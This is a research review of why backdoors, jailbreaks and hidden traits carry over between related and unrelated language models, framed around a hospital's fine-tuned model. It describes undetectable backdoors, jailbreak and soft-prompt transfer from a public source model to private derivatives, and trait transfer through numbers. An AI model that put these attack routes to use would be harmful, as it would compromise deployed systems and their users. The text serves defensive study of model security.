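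In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple classifiers a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Attackers can evade today's scanners with simpler methods, since these scanners already perform poorly when the trigger is a topic or the triggered behaviour varies.

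### Backdoors outside research

None of these scanning studies documents a backdoor that an attacker planted in the weights of a public model outside research. The backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face came from researchers or a detection competition. Bulut cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public models that the auditors had not altered. The first flagged one model and gave no verdict on the remaining 102, and the second flagged two. These results are only weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because the available methods would miss many kinds of backdoor.

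The closest thing to a real case involves censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the assistant version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, and politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same comparison on Llama 2 did not show this effect, which suggests that the difference came from Qwen's post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues call the behaviour deliberate in places, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the comparison can't establish intent.

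## Hypotheses for why adversarial effects carry over between models

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, a jailbreak prompt made on one model can work on another, and a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences from lists of numbers. There are four main explanations for such transfer. Fine-tuning may change too little of the source model to remove the effect. Separately trained models may rely on the same fragile patterns in their data. They may also divide up their inputs in similar ways, so that one change to an input causes errors in all of them. Models that start from the same weights may respond to the same training data with similar weight changes.

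Which other models share the weaknesses of the hospital's model depends on which explanation is right. If weaknesses pass on only through copied weights, the hospital can avoid a weakness by choosing a different source model, but this will help much less if models learn the same weaknesses from the web.

### How little fine-tuning changes

If fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged, an adversarial effect should persist in derived models, fade as training moves the weights further from their starting values, and be absent from models with no common ancestor. The latent backdoor in face-recognition models fits this pattern well, since it failed once the user trained the layers that held it.

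But the amount that fine-tuning changes a model is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether an effect survives. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on clean data, they nearly erased one backdoor but left another fully working. The direction of the change also matters, as the gradient account implies, so a better explanation is that an effect survives when fine-tuning does not happen to change the model in a way that weakens it.

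### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

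average of min y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

Suppose a faint texture scores 0.5 on average in favour of the right class, and an attacker can shift the score by 0.8 without visibly changing the picture. The attacker can then lower the average to −0.3, so the texture favours the wrong class. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using the texture, because it improves accuracy on unaltered pictures. If several networks learn to use it, an attacker can fool them all with one altered picture.

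To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a classifier gave it a wrong label, then used that label for training. To a person, a picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". Networks trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always given the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

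In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint visible cues could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. They can't explain the version with fixed labels, where those cues point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the altered pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but this is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile features.

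Some adversarial examples do not transfer, however. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%. A standard attack fooled the intended network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the non-transferring examples, the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5%, so it had learned nothing useful about the true classes.

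Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples came from useful features, and that the result strengthened the link between such features and transfer. Both sides are right, because networks have individual flaws as well as shared ones. An attacker who wants to reach many models needs the shared flaws.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) challenges the idea that models widely share these features. Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures that contained only fragile features, using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches. In the worst case, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for networks trained on pictures that contained only robust features. Adversarial examples made under one training method also rarely fooled networks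 trained by another. Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts specific to a training method, and compare them to a backdoor pattern. This limit may matter less for language models, since nearly all of them are first trained to predict the next token.

### Similar boundaries and shared directions

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs to which it gives different labels. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close these boundaries are in different models. For neural networks that read handwritten digits, an adversarial change had to be 1.64 in size on average to cross the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first in the same direction, so a change of about 2 would typically cross both. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only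 to 0.63.

They also counted the independent directions in which an input was vulnerable. The loss rises fastest along its gradient, but a change at an angle to the gradient can still be large enough to fool the network. If each direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, the number of directions at right angles to one another is at most

1/α².

The more adversarial directions each of two networks has, the more likely it is that some overlap. For a given input, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient of a network's loss. "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports 44 perpendicular adversarial directions per input in one simple network, about 25 of which also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the figures were only 15 and 2, so the paper's headline figure of about 25 shared directions is not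 typical of all networks.

The boundary explanation predicts that accurate but fragile models for the same task will often share weaknesses, even if their designs differ. Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which they did not. They added a mark to pictures of threes and sevens, using two central pixels that had opposite signs for a three and the same sign for a seven. A linear model cannot use this mark, but a quadratic one can, because it can multiply the two pixels. On the original pictures, over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the models. With the mark, both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. The boundaries no longer matched because the models relied on different features.

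*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why some models share directions of weakness and others don't. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. As a result, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, activating one feature by 1 also raises the measured value of the other by 0.3. An attacker can add up many such side effects.

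In small artificial networks, the attacks that a standard search found closely matched the ones this geometry predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer between networks trained from different random weights was 5% when the training inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes and forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. When the networks had enough dimensions for every feature, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

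This is the clearest demonstration that shared data can produce shared weaknesses without shared weights, though only in toy networks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 with ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) has a similar limitation. It shows that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models, but it could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness in a standard image network.

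### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. But two research teams found that images designed to jailbreak one vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, hardly ever worked on another. To explain the difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input. They expect attacks on a model's internal representations to transfer only if the other model represents things in nearly the same coordinates.

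Their argument starts with two networks that always give the same answer. The first turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one model uses φ(x) as its representation and w as its weights, and a second uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the two models give the same output for every input, including altered ones. Any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly.

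If an attacker adds the same δ directly to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. For example, suppose the first network represents a picture as (a, b) and reads only the first number, while the second represents it as (b, a) and reads only the second. Adding 3 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's output by 3 but doesn't change the second's.

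If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of the effect, relative to the effect on the first network, is about

√(2/(πH)).

With 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.2%. The chance that the effect exceeds 10% is less than three in a billion. (The paper says that the size of the effect falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by its own formula only the chance of a large effect does.)

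Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 pictures of one class to a chosen wrong class. Changes to the pictures worked about as well or slightly less well on new classifiers. Changes to an inner layer worked far less well on new classifiers, even when the changes were larger or optimised on up to seven classifiers at once. Some attacks on the earliest layer did transfer, perhaps because the classifiers had not yet diverged much there.

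For language models, the team used soft prompts. A model normally converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies these lists directly, so it need not match any real text. The team optimised soft prompts of 80 lists to jailbreak each of eight models, with five runs per model. When tested on other models that use lists of the same length, the soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful answers. Their success on the original models varied a lot between runs, which makes this result less certain.

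The team also searched for text jailbreaks on 16 vision-language models, optimising each one on two models and testing it on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across those 14. It tended to be higher on models with the same underlying language model, while sharing a vision component made little difference. So text attacks can transfer between such models, but they do not always. The models received no images, so the experiment in effect tested only their language models.

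The experiment most relevant to the hospital used 13 closely related models. The team fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way. Soft prompts consistently transferred among these copies, many as successfully as on the copy they were made for. The copies' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. An attacker could therefore use the hospital's public source model to develop both text prompts and attacks on the private model's internal states. But soft prompts work only if the attacker can feed numerical vectors directly into the model, which an ordinary chatbot does not allow. The copies were also fine-tuned for at most 800 steps, and longer training might make them less similar.

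The explanation for failed image jailbreaks is less convincing. Every vision-language model receives a picture in the same form, so by Gupta and colleagues' own definition, changing its pixels is an attack on the input. They treat pictures as more like changes to internal representations, because an adapter translates them for a language model that originally learned only from text. They support this by showing that image attacks do transfer when the attacks are optimised after the adapter, directly on what the language model receives. This shows that the models differ in their adapters. It also means that sharing an input format is not enough for attacks to transfer, and that two models must respond to the altered input in similar ways.

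### Similarity between language models

If similar responses matter, jailbreaks should transfer better between language models that are more similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampling ten answers to each. They measured similarity by running 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and checking how often the same prompts were close together in two models' internal representations. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This link was strong for every very similar pair, but also for some dissimilar pairs.

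They also made models more similar on purpose by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks made on the student then worked better on the teacher. The student never received the teacher's weights or its answers to harmful requests, so shared data was enough to increase transfer. This does not prove that similar representations were the cause, because the training also made the student's answers more like the teacher's.

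More similar models don't always share more jailbreaks. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured similarity differently, using CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. The correlation between CKA and jailbreak transfer was +0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families, where more similar models tended to share fewer jailbreaks. Models within a family often share weights, training data or both, which could explain the strong correlation even if similarity doesn't cause transfer.

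Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. Transferred jailbreaks then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the five models they defended. Before the training, they had succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable of the five. But the training also taught the models to refuse, and in most cases it protected them against direct attacks too. The models may therefore have become harder to jailbreak regardless of how much they resembled any other model.

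It helps reconcile these studies with the argument of Gupta and colleagues that rotating one model's representations changes the cosine but not CKA. Some pairs of unrelated language models in their study had CKA scores as high as 0.99 but cosines near zero, so the models arranged their inputs similarly but in different coordinates. A text jailbreak might still transfer between such models, but a soft prompt should not. Correspondingly, Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating the internal features of their toy networks does not change the best attack on the input.

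### A common starting point

The fourth explanation concerns training rather than attacks on finished models. The shared-start theorem supports it for a small first training step. Tang and colleagues showed that a shared start greatly strengthens transfer through numbers but is not necessary for it.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token, suggests why. Students picked up the teacher's preference for an animal whether or not they shared its starting weights or training data, and students identical to the teacher before training had no consistent advantage. In tests with larger models and other model families, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

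But a teacher that loves bears also gives the word "bear" a higher probability, so the student may simply learn from that. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the team removed animal names from the training signal. Transfer then fell sharply between copies of the same model but did not disappear. From a small Pythia model to a larger one, it almost vanished. Any model can apparently learn from a signal that refers to the trait, while a more hidden signal works best between models with the same weights. (Some words related to the animals may have remained, so even the second signal might not be entirely hidden.)

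### The cases compared

The table compares the four explanations across the main ways effects pass to derived models. "Silent" means the explanation gives no reason to expect either result. The entries for backdoors are inferences, because the main studies of fragile features and decision boundaries did not test backdoors.

| Case | Fine-tuning changes little | Shared fragile features | Similar boundaries | Shared start |
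|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor survives clean fine-tuning | Predicts | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Fine-tuning activates a backdoor | Contradicted, except with frozen layers | Silent | Silent | Predicts in part |
| Jailbreaks transfer within a family | Predicts | Predicts transfer, but not the family's advantage | Predicts | Silent |
| Trait passes through numbers between copies of one model | Silent | Contradicted | Silent | Predicts |
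| Trait passes between unrelated models | Silent | Predicts | Silent | Contradicted if a shared start is necessary |

Backdoors that fine-tuning activates are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning changes little, because a short run of ordinary training can activate them. The shared-start explanation fits these backdoors better, because the attacker prepares the exact weights the user starts training from. But it doesn't explain why Gloaguen and colleagues' attack worked worst when the attacker had correctly guessed the user's dataset.

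Fragile features explain why jailbreaks transfer at all, but not why they transfer so much better between related models. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, one set of prompts worked far better on models derived from Llama-2-7B than on those derived from Llama-2-13B, although the two source models probably learned from much the same text. The boundary explanation is consistent with this difference, since fine-tuned copies of one model should have especially similar boundaries, but it does not explain why the two source models should differ so much.

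The results with number sequences contradict the fragile-feature explanation, because Qwen2.5 learned nothing from numbers that affected a copy of the teacher. The results with preferences hidden in ordinary text fit the explanation, since those preferences usually passed between model families.

### Shared weights and shared data

Some of these effects depend on shared weights. A backdoor that an attacker edits into a finished model can reach only models derived from it, and a backdoor designed to activate after fine-tuning requires the weights the attacker prepared. Soft prompts transfer only between models whose internal coordinates closely match, which in practice has meant fine-tuned copies of one model. Traits hidden in number sequences also transfer much more strongly between copies of the same model.

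Other effects can carry over when two models only share training data, or when one is trained on data the other generated. These include adversarial images that fool separately trained networks, many text jailbreaks, and preferences carried by ordinary text. If the hospital switched from Llama to Gemma, it would avoid a backdoor in the Llama weights, but a text jailbreak might still work.

Poisoned web text can spread both ways, first through a shared page to unrelated models and then through each model's weights to its descendants.

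The four explanations overlap enough to reduce to two. Fragile features and similar boundaries both describe what separately trained models have in common. Features are more basic, since the marked threes and sevens showed that boundaries can diverge when models rely on different features. The other two explanations both describe how training moves weights from their starting point. The direction of that movement affects whether a backdoor survives and whether a student picks up a hidden trait.

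These two accounts probably can't be combined into one that still makes useful predictions. A text jailbreak changes no weights and can work on models with no common ancestor, so training from a shared start can't explain it. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger that someone edits into a model file matches no pattern in natural data, so an unrelated model has no way to learn it. The broader claim that similar models behave similarly is too vague to predict which effects survive fine-tuning, and it is wrong when a close derivative has a backdoor that its source model lacks.

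### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could make two altered copies of a model that still give exactly the same answers. In the first, they would shuffle the order of the numbers that layers pass to each other. In the second, they would keep the order but rescale pairs of weight matrices so that their products stayed the same. Tan and colleagues combined both kinds of change in their defence. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that randomly permuting weights might block attacks on internal representations.

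The experimenter would then test each copy with attacks crafted against the original, and train it on number sequences generated by a teacher derived from the original. The table gives the expected results.

| Test | Shuffled copy | Rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreak, before any training | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Soft prompt, before any training | Fails | Unchanged |
| Trait in numbers, if any model can learn it from the data | Unchanged | Roughly unchanged |
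| Trait in numbers, if it depends on how the starting weights respond to training | Unchanged | Weaker or erratic |

The first two rows follow from the arithmetic and would confirm that the copies were correct. The last two rows distinguish between the rival explanations, because rescaling changes how strongly each weight responds to training and shuffling does not. If a rescaled student learned the number sequences as well as the original but did not pick up the trait, that would be strong evidence for the shared-start explanation. The same comparison would work for a backdoor that fine-tuning completes.

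Jailbreaks need a different comparison, because shuffling and rescaling cannot affect them before training. An experimenter could use models like those of Tang and colleagues, which share initial weights, training data, both or neither, but would also need fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. The experimenter could train each model to refuse one harmless topic, such as cooking, and search for prompts that overcome the refusal. If fragile features explain most of the transfer, prompts should transfer best between models that share training data. If copied weights matter more, prompts should transfer well only between the fine-tuned copies.

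The experimenter would first need to check the models' initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had all started from the same ones, so the researchers had to train replacements.
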